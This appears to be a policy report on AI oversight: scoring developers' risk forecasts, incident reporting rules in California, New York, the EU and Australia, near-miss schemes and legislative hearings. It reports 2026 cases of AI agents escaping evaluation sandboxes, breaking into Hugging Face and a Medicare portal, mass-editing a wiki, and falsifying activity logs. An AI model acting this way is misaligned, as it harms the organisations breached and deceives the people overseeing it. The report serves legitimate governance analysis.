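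Overseers can get round this by scoring forecasts of more frequent events that would have to come before a disaster, or that show the same weakness. For a model with a cybersecurity filter, a developer might forecast:

- whether outside testers will get past the filter within 30 days of release;
- whether an audit will find traffic that the filter does not cover;
- how many accounts the company will suspend for attempted attacks in the next quarter;
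- how the next model will score on a fixed hacking test.

Suppose the developer believes that one of these events has a 20% chance and reports 2%, again understating it by a factor of ten. The Brier penalty is 0.18², or 0.0324, which is 400 times the penalty for the 1% disaster. Evidence of the understatement also arrives sooner. In 20 independent forecasts of this kind, about four of the events should happen. If 2% were right, the chance of four or more would be below one in 1,000.

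This method tests only part of the argument. Overseers can score a developer's forecasts about the filter, and perhaps about attempted attacks. Hopefully, there will never be enough successful attacks to score the developer's estimate of how likely one is to cause a catastrophe. A developer with a good forecasting record on the filter has earned some trust in its judgement, but it could still be badly wrong about what happens after an attacker gets through.

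The count of precursor events also depends on how hard someone looks. A developer that forecasts few suspensions can make the forecast come true by investigating fewer accounts. Attacks by outside testers are a better basis for scoring, because the developer doesn't control how hard the testers try.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Even a long, well-calibrated record does not show that a forecaster knows anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster with no knowledge of a subject can become well calibrated in the long run, whatever the outcomes are.

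A simple version of the method uses only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, so the forecaster never has to examine what it is forecasting. For each probability it has used, it tallies how often the event happened. Suppose the event has happened more than 40% of the time when the forecaster said 40%, and less than 50% of the time when it said 50%. For the next forecast, it picks between 40% and 50% at random. If the event happens, the 40% tally gets worse or the 50% tally gets better, depending on which number it picked. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. With the right odds of picking each number, the gains and losses nearly cancel on average, whatever the outcome. The forecaster can get closer to perfect calibration by using a finer set of probabilities.

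The random choice is essential. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew it could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it whenever the forecast was higher.

A more sophisticated test does not necessarily prevent an uninformed forecaster from passing. In *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003), Sandroni considered any test that runs for a set period and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. He treated the test as a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and an opponent chooses those probabilities. A forecaster who knew the opponent's choice could pass by stating the true probabilities. By a standard theorem of game theory, a forecaster who doesn't know it can pass just as reliably, whatever the opponent chooses, by selecting a forecasting method at random from a suitable mixture.

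Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) to tests with no fixed end. Their result covers tests whose verdict at any point depends only on the outcomes and forecasts so far, not on what the forecaster would have predicted later. That includes most tests a regulator would think of using.

AI developers are unlikely to cheat in this way, because the methods need far more forecasts than a company would make about its risk tiers, and there are easier ways to improve a score. A developer that chooses its own questions can forecast many things that are nearly certain, such as whether next month's model will pass a test that the last five passed. Its record will then look excellent but won't show how well it forecasts the hard cases. Overseers should therefore choose at least some of the questions, and compare each score with what a simple rule,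 such as "the same as last time", would have achieved.

### Comparing forecasters

An overseer can do better by asking several forecasters the same questions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison will pick out that forecaster unless the other's forecasts become nearly the same. Feinberg and Stewart reached a related result in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008).

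The comparison uses the probability that each forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose A says 20% and B says 50% for each of 20 independent events, and four of the events happen. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Each one that doesn't happen multiplies them by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The result is

0.4⁴ × 1.6¹⁶, or about 47 to 1 in favour of A.

An ignorant forecaster tested alone can pass by adjusting its forecasts to its past errors. If it is tested alongside a rival who knows the probabilities, it can't both pass and match the rival, because it doesn't know what the rival will forecast next. This comparison can expose an ignorant forecaster only if it can't copy, so forecasters should submit sealed forecasts simultaneously. If no forecaster is well informed, the comparison only identifies the least bad one.

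Forecasts under the EU measure are hard to compare because each company estimates when its own models will pass its own tiers. Companies may also base their answers on estimates they produced together, which could remove the disagreement the AI Office would learn most from. The office could also ask every signatory a few common questions, such as how likely it is that any company will have a model that reaches a given score on a given test by a given date. Staff within a company could answer separately too, and the spread of their answers would give an overseer more information than the average alone.

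### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Outside forecasters have tended to expect AI to improve more slowly than it has. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records on earlier questions, forecast long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares some of their answers with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

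Those answers would get Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, while an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad miss proves little, since events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times. But both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. All four results probably reflect the same burst of progress, so they are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be. The direction of the error still matters, because underestimating progress leads to safeguards that arrive too late.

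This is a reason to be cautious about survey-based estimates, which the EU measure allows. A developer knows its training plans and the results of its unreleased models, so it should be able to forecast its own models better than outsiders can. If its forecasting record is no better than theirs, it is either not using what it knows or not reporting it.

A developer could, with little effort, publish a record of every forecast with its date, probability, deadline, outcome and score, including forecasts about projects the developer later abandoned. The full list is important because a developer that publishes only a selection can leave out its mistakes.

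### Forecasts tied to action

Forecasts are most useful when they affect what a developer does. The EU Code requires frameworks to describe, in general terms, the safeguards the developer would need once a model reaches each tier. METR's template gives examples of such commitments, though METR warns that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient.

| If a model reaches this tier | Before developing it | Before using or releasing it |
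|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence: solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the model | Before release: identity checks for advanced hacking functions, monitoring for misuse, filters |
| AI research: completes, half the time, realistic projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles the speed of researchers' work | The same security, with protection against insiders and the model's own escape; disclosure to government and the public | Before internal use: limits on what the model can do unsupervised, and a safety case approved by a governance board and an outside organisation |

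An overseer doesn't need to score any probabilities to check whether a developer kept a promise such as "If the model passes X, we do Y." But the "before developing" column requires a forecast, because the developer has to prepare before it knows what the model can do.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model will pass the cyber tier within five months and a 50% chance that it will within twelve, and that the required security takes nine months to build. If the developer plans around the twelve-month figure, it can wait three months before starting, but there is a 50% chance that the model will pass the tier before the security is ready. To keep that chance at 10%, the developer would have to finish in five months, so it should have started four months ago. It must build faster, slow its training, or accept a higher chance of having a dangerous model that it can't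 protect. An overseer given only the twelve-month estimate would not know that the developer is already late.

Exceptions weaken these promises. Some frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses that let a developer consider going ahead because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. At a July 2026 taskforce meeting of the Code's signatories, the AI Office, as chair, said developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A developer with such a clause could forecast how likely it is to use the clause in the next year, and if the forecast is 60%, the overseer should not count on the promise.

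Forecasts that compare two decisions are harder to score. A developer might say that the chance of a serious incident is 3% if it releases now and 2.5% if it waits three months for more tests. If it releases now, nobody can score the second forecast. A developer that wants to release can therefore understate the benefit of waiting without hurting its score. In theory a regulator could encourage honest forecasts by sometimes choosing between the options at random, but no regulator would do that with a dangerous model. The regulator can instead ask someone with no stake in the release for the same pair of forecasts, and investigate further if they differ widely from the developer's.

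### Shaded forecasts and targets

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters care about nothing except their score. Developers also care about release dates, investors and regulation. Suppose a developer believes there is a 30% chance that its next model will cross the threshold for a risk tier, and any forecast of 20% or more brings an inspection that would delay the release at a cost of $10 million. Reporting 19% would avoid the inspection and worsen the developer's expected Brier score by only 0.0121. To remove this incentive with fines, a regulator would have to charge more than $800 million per point of Brier score. No plausible fine is that large, so a regulator should avoid making a costly duty depend only on the developer's own forecast.

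Developers can also have reasons to overstate their progress. A company raising money may want investors to think that a powerful model is close, and a company that favours strict rules for its competitors may want legislators to think so. An overseer who assumes that every developer understates its progress could therefore correct a forecast in the wrong direction. Comparing what a company tells different audiences is safer. If it tells investors to expect an ability within a year but tells the AI Office that the chance is 10%, the office can ask it to explain the difference.

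Developers can also influence the events they forecast. A research team that sees "50% by December" in a company document may treat December as a deadline, and competitors who read it may speed up their own work. A developer that has forecast a slow rise in risk has a reason to postpone the test that would prove it wrong, or to interpret a borderline result as below the tier. Filing forecasts confidentially with the regulator reduces the pressure from competitors, but only an outside tester working to a fixed schedule stops a developer from postponing the test.

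Overseers can reduce these pressures by using forecasts and test results for different purposes. A high forecast could lead to minor steps, such as an earlier meeting or an extra test, while more burdensome duties would begin only when an evaluator finds that a model has passed the tier or can't rule it out. The developer then has little reason to distort its forecast. Protections such as security against theft are an exception because they must be in place before the model exists. For these, the overseer could base the deadline on the earliest credible forecast among several independent ones, so that one company's low forecast does not delay the work.

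## Reporting incidents before the facts are complete

When a model has broken into someone's computers, the developer has to decide whether to tell the victim and the overseer immediately, before it has all the facts, or after an investigation that may take weeks. An early notice may name the wrong model or understate the damage. Waiting would make the notice more accurate, but in the meantime the victim may delete logs it needs, and other attackers may find the same weakness.

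Developers also have reasons to wait longer than the victims of an incident would like. Suppose an early warning saves the victim $100,000 if the developer's suspicion is right, and a false alarm wastes $5,000 of the victim's staff time. The victim would want a warning whenever the suspicion has more than about a 5% chance of being right (5,000/105,000). But suppose a false alarm costs the developer $50,000 in legal fees and bad press, while a timely warning saves it only $50,000. The developer would do best to wait until it is 50% sure.

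A legal deadline closes this gap only if it starts running before the investigation ends. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from its rules for general-purpose models, meet this condition. The deadline starts running once a provider finds a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

An imprecise first account can still be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's account that month attributed the breach to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, as the main cause. Even with the vaguer July account, Hugging Face knew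 which company to question.

### First notice, updates and final report

Staged reporting lets a developer give an early warning without claiming to know all the facts. The developer sends a short first notice, corrects and adds to it during the investigation, and explains the causes at the end. The incident in this example is invented.

| Stage | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | What happened, whether it has stopped, what the developer doesn't know, a named contact, and the date of the next update | "On 3 March one of our models entered your records server without permission. We have stopped it. We do not know whether it read personal data. Please keep all logs from 1 March. We will write again by 10 March." |
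| Update | New findings and corrections | "The model opened two files, neither of which contained personal data. It also reached a second server, which we missed in our first notice." |
| Final report | Causes, full extent, repairs, and evidence that the repairs work | "Nobody was monitoring this type of test at weekends. We now monitor it at all times, and an outside tester has checked the new system." |

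The update in the example corrects a mistake in the first notice. If overseers treat such corrections as evidence of bad faith, developers will learn to delay their first notice. An overseer can reasonably object, however, if the developer knew about the second server on 3 March and left it out.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models uses all three stages. After the first report, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer could therefore postpone its final report by keeping an incident open, though it would have to keep sending updates.

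California requires one report with a short description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. A developer that learns more may amend the report but doesn't have to. The state could therefore receive a prompt notice and never find out the cause.

### Deadlines and triggers

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Code sets specific deadlines in days.

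| Rules | First report due | What the developer must send later |
|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Whatever the new state office requires by rule |
| EU Code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Updates and a final report |
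| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Updates and a final report |
| EU Code: death | 10 days | Updates and a final report |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | Updates and a final report |

California's 15-day report goes to the Office of Emergency Services and its urgent report goes to law enforcement, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025).

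The deadlines matter only if the event is a reportable incident, meaning one that the law obliges a developer to notify. California's law calls this a "critical safety incident", which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury;
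- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour.

Someone has already suffered harm in the first three cases, so a report under the 24-hour rule can come before any injury only in the fourth. In the others, it can at best prevent more injuries. The developer of a leading model also wouldn't have to tell the state if a thief copied the model's weights, as long as nobody got hurt. Winshell (2025) pointed out this gap in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, just after the legislature passed the bill.

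The EU's definition covers more kinds of harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes four outcomes from the AI Act: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised.

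The definition of a reportable incident can stay vague for years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the term still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A government that waits for a perfect definition may get no reports in the meantime. It could start with a list of clear cases, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and add to it.

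### Events in 2026 that the definitions miss

Several AI models acted without authorisation on other organisations' systems in 2026, and California's law apparently required no report on any of them.

| Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face, July | Below the threshold, according to the state | OpenAI filed a report |
| Anthropic's three test incidents, disclosed in July | Not covered | Anthropic informed the Commission |
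| OpenAI agents' use of a German wiki, May to July | Not covered | Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report |
| OpenAI agents' activity on RubyGems, a software registry, May | No known death or injury | OpenAI had filed no formal report by 18 September |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal, June | No known death or injury | No clear fit with the Act's four outcomes |

New York's shorter deadline would probably not have helped even if its law had been in force, because its definitions closely match California's.

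An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the breach didn't kill or injure anyone, and it began in a safety evaluation, which the law excludes.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Mission Local reports that agents falsified parts of their activity logs, so OpenAI might have had to report the breach as the fourth kind of incident. But the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and under the law the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

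State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both S.B. 53 and its vetoed predecessor, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the breach. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI also wants California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That wording fits the Hugging Face and Medicare cases well, but it fits the German wiki case less well because agents were posting messages on a public site. A duty to monitor also would not, by itself, require developers to report what they find to the state.

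The legal position in the EU is less clear. A break-in that exposes some data but destroys nothing doesn't obviously lead to any of the Act's four outcomes. But the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so the voluntary Code could require a company to report an event that the Act may not cover. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that similar incidents in future may not qualify. The Act also has exemptions for research, though Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

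OpenAI seems to have interpreted its duty narrowly. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* suggests that OpenAI may regard only its most serious incidents as reportable. Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a security flaw, while OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

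Accounts of the German wiki case conflict. On 7 September, when journalists asked about it, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Regnier may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face. If reporters who follow the Commission closely can't establish which incidents a company has reported, other people are unlikely to. The Commission could fix this by publishing a list of the reports it receives, with only the company, the date and the type of incident.

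### How the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents became public

When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had breached its systems, it did not know who was responsible. Days later, OpenAI publicly linked the attack to its own testing. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported that the Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification from OpenAI, but would not describe what the company had told it.

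Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The next day, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before publication and would send more information, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, "before publication" must mean before it announced its own role, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach.

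Giving officials private notice before a public announcement is sensible because it lets them check whether anyone else is in danger. But the public can't tell how early the notice came or what it contained. The Commission could have had the main facts for a week or received a phone call an hour before the announcement. The difference matters to any European organisation that might have been a victim.

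The public learned about two other cases from outsiders. In early September, four researchers published an investigation of the German wiki. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that they traced 14,666 edits, made between 11 May and 2 July, to 3,103 agents. The day after publication, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A week after the wiki investigation, independent researchers published the RubyGems case.

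OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for announcing incidents that California's law did not require them to report. But their announcements don't show how many incidents other developers have had. When KQED looked into this in July, no other leading developer had disclosed a similar event. Meta has since done so.

### The Medicare notification

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a portal for Australian Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. The government found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information. Australia had no law requiring OpenAI to report the incident, so the case shows how one developer reported an incident when it could choose when to do so and through which channel.

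Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the first part of the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The later dates come from press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent accesses the portal. In eastern Australia it is already the early morning of 19 June. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past training and evaluation runs. |
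| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw and reports it to the national cyber security centre. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials learn of the incident. |
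| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the incident public. |
| 6 October | At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises for the delay. |

Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted those affected. He said the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", Information Age reported.

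Australia gained little from the wait. According to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had been doing until the technical briefing on 22 September, even after OpenAI had investigated for four weeks. OpenAI could have offered that briefing in August. The security flaw was still there when the agency checked on 15 September, at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident, and anyone else who found it during that time could have used it.

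The 92 days between the access and the notice to the prime minister's office include three separate delays, and each needs a different remedy.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done. A reporting deadline would not have shortened this delay, because such deadlines usually run from the date of discovery; only better monitoring would have. Kwon agreed that perhaps nobody would have found the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email, so Australia could not rely on its own detection either.

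OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to send a notice. This is the delay that a legal deadline can reduce. If the incident had been reportable and the reporting period had started on 12 August, the notice would have been due on 15 August under New York's 72-hour rule, 17 August under the EU Code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches, or 27 August under California's 15-day rule. Internal plans are a poor substitute for a deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a survey of company practice, quotes OpenAI as saying it had formal response plans for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalating them and staff on call.

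The last nine days of the delay were within the Australian government. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that also receives tips from the public, so staff first had to work out whether the flaw was real. Senior officials learned about the incident much later than the technical team. A government can avoid such delays by naming one office that receives notices from AI developers at any hour and confirms receipt. If no confirmation arrives within a day, the developer should call the office.

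OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). At the same hearing, Anthropic said it would notify the Australian authorities within days or sooner. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government is considering. These promises are voluntary, and a company can change them as it can change its safety framework.

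### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Pilots and airlines have reported near misses to a central body for half a century, a practice prompted by a crash near Washington. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction for landing at Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

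The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can use it to report their own mistakes and dangers they notice. NASA runs the system, so reports do not go directly to the FAA, which punishes pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details, warns the industry about urgent hazards, and puts many reports in a public database.

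Such a scheme would give a regulator more incidents to learn from. Suppose that one in 100 unauthorised break-ins by AI models leads to serious harm. After 50 independent break-ins, there is a 61% chance (0.99^50) that none has caused serious harm. A regulator that hears only about serious harm would therefore probably have received no reports. If it also heard about near misses, it would have 50 cases to study. It could then check whether the same type of test kept leading to break-ins, and warn other developers before one caused serious harm.

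Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system for harmful events involving AI because even well-designed safety rules cannot prevent every bad outcome. Reports would show which harms occur in practice. Existing agencies will have the power to address some of these, and legislators can learn from the rest where new powers are needed. The argument is mainly about harm after release, but it applies at least as well to companies' internal tests, because regulators are even less likely to find out about those on their own.

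*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that proposals for AI incident reporting have different and sometimes conflicting goals. A regulator needs names and evidence to punish violations, but to learn from mistakes it needs many candid reports, and people will send fewer of those if they expect punishment. In aviation, different agencies handle the two tasks. California's Office of Emergency Services could collect near-miss reports in the same way, since the attorney general enforces the law.

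The EU Code requires developers to update a Model Report after a near miss, but they can finish a new assessment first, so a prompt notice is still needed.

### Too many reports

Near-miss reporting could overwhelm the people who read the reports. Services Australia took a day and a half to notice one email. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents and was using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. If the company had to report each edit to the German wiki separately, that one case would produce 14,666 reports.

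Overseers can reduce the number by grouping related events and by asking for less detail about the minor ones. One possible arrangement is:

| Event | Report |
|---|---|
| A model enters or changes another organisation's system without permission | First notice to the victim and the overseer within 72 hours, then updates and a final report |
| A model gets past one of the developer's safeguards, but another stops it | One-page report within 15 days |
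| The first safeguard stops the attempt | Quarterly count, with a description of any new type of attempt |

The wiki case would then need one first notice covering all the edits. The quarterly count would show whether attempts were becoming more common, without anyone having to read thousands of files. Someone still has to sort the reports, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list sorting among the decisions California has yet to make in carrying out its law.

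Developers could abuse the lower categories by reporting serious events as minor. The overseer should therefore be able to request the full records for a sample of events from each quarterly count. If one in 20 events is in the wrong category, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one misclassified event (1 − 0.95^60).

### Legal exposure and secrecy

Company lawyers have good reason to worry about early notices, because a report written in the first three days may contain mistakes that a prosecutor or victim later quotes in court. After OpenAI notified Australia, Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. A developer that had found a similar incident and told nobody would not have faced such an inquiry.

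According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission makes clear in its reporting template that a developer does not admit wrongdoing by filing a report. The regulator can still use the facts in the report.

Aviation offers stronger protection. The FAA generally won't fine a pilot or suspend their licence for a violation they reported to NASA within ten days, provided that the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and that the pilot has no recent record of violations.

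AI developers would need a narrower version of the protection pilots get for reporting incidents, because a large company can plan around the rules in ways a single pilot can't. A regulator could promise not to use a prompt and honest near-miss report as evidence for a fine, but still punish the same conduct if it finds other evidence. Victims should keep their right to sue. The company should lose the protection if it reports late, leaves out important facts or lets the same thing happen again. Without the last condition, a developer could keep running a dangerous test and file a report each time.

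A notice that explains how a model got into a system could help criminals do the same, particularly before the owner has fixed the flaw. The developer can give the technical details to the owner through a secure channel and leave them out of the public version. Australia had closed the Medicare portal and moved the data by the time Albanese announced the breach. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach first, so the initial notice should also propose a publication date.

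Confidential reports, however, do little to warn other developers. S.B. 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the public may never learn that a report exists. In aviation, NASA solves this by publishing reports without names. That works when thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but readers could often guess which of a handful of AI companies had written a report. The overseer could instead combine several cases and publish only the type of test, the type of failure and the fix, though it would have to wait until it had enough cases to hide the source.

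Published counts of incidents, like counts of suspended accounts, depend on how hard each developer looks. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and will probably find more incidents. If overseers or journalists rank companies by the number of incidents, they will reward the ones that look least. They can avoid this by asking every developer to report how much activity it reviewed, over what period, and how it searched, along with its incident count.

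## Hearings, information demands and private briefings

An overseer that asks questions can choose the subject, whereas a developer that files an incident notice chooses what to put in it. The information the overseer gets still depends on who answers and on what happens if they refuse.

| Form | What it can get | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | A company's position, on the record and in front of its competitors | The company usually picks the witness |
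| Sworn testimony under subpoena | Attendance by an unwilling company, and a stronger reason to tell the truth | A witness under oath can still honestly say "I don't know" |
| Written questions | Exact answers that specialists have checked, from several companies at once | Lawyers have time to remove anything useful |
| Regulator's request for information | The documents and test data behind a claim | The public rarely sees the answers |
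| Closed briefing | Details of unreleased models and unfixed security flaws | Nobody outside the room can challenge what the company says |

Written questions can produce very little information. On 16 September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to the UK's AI minister about the government's approach to regulation. In his reply, Narayan (2026) enclosed a newspaper article he had written and said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

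### Three hearings in nine days

Between 5 and 13 October 2026, elected bodies in three countries questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in public.

| | New York City Council, 5 October | Australian parliamentary committee, Sydney, 6 October | House of Commons committee, London, 13 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was called | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
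| Who came | Staff from four companies; former employees | OpenAI's strategy chief; Anthropic's head of safeguards and its special envoy | Staff from all four companies; former employees; officials |
| Pressure to attend | Threats of a subpoena, and one actual subpoena | A public call to appear, which OpenAI's chief executive declined | Formal letters with a deadline for confirming |
| Main subjects | Size of the catastrophic risk, legal liability, kill switches | The Medicare breach and whether there were others | Binding rules, access for state testers, directors' responsibility |
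| Main result | No company gave a number | An apology, an explanation and some figures | A split over binding rules |

### New York: sworn witnesses and no number

The witnesses in New York testified under oath. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Three of the four companies sent policy staff, while Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

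SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the exception. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reported that the council had subpoenaed it by 29 September. The company replied by letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, and the city then pursued legal action, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. The subpoena did lead SpaceXAI to testify, eleven days after the hearing. In BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*, Menin, the council's speaker, called its testimony "simply unacceptable".

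Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, did not know the figure. Dwyer did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called this answer "flippant at best".

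The answer gave the council useful grounds for further questions. Dwyer added that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. If OpenAI finds a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable and continues to train models, it presumably believes that each one carries a smaller risk. A council member could have asked whether OpenAI believed this, and asked to see the case for the model then in training. OpenAI might have replied that the 1% referred to the whole industry, but the council would then have known what the figure covered.

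Individuals were more willing to give an estimate. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, told the council he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. A month earlier, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance at above 10% that AI would threaten the survival of the species within ten years, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. These are personal opinions about the technology as a whole, so they reveal little about the risk from any one model. But a committee could reasonably ask Anthropic why it can't give a number when one of its researchers can.

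### Sydney: questions about a particular event

Both houses of the Australian parliament had set up the Joint Select Committee on AI on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). After the Medicare breach became public, the committee called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI declined and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. The Straits Times thought Kwon was senior enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but noted that Altman would have drawn more coverage.

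The committee probably lost more publicity than information because Altman was absent. Kwon confirmed that OpenAI's agents had gained access to data on at least five federal and state government websites. Information Age reported that the company was using about 7,000 specialised chips to search for other incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Kwon also said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to making models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage".

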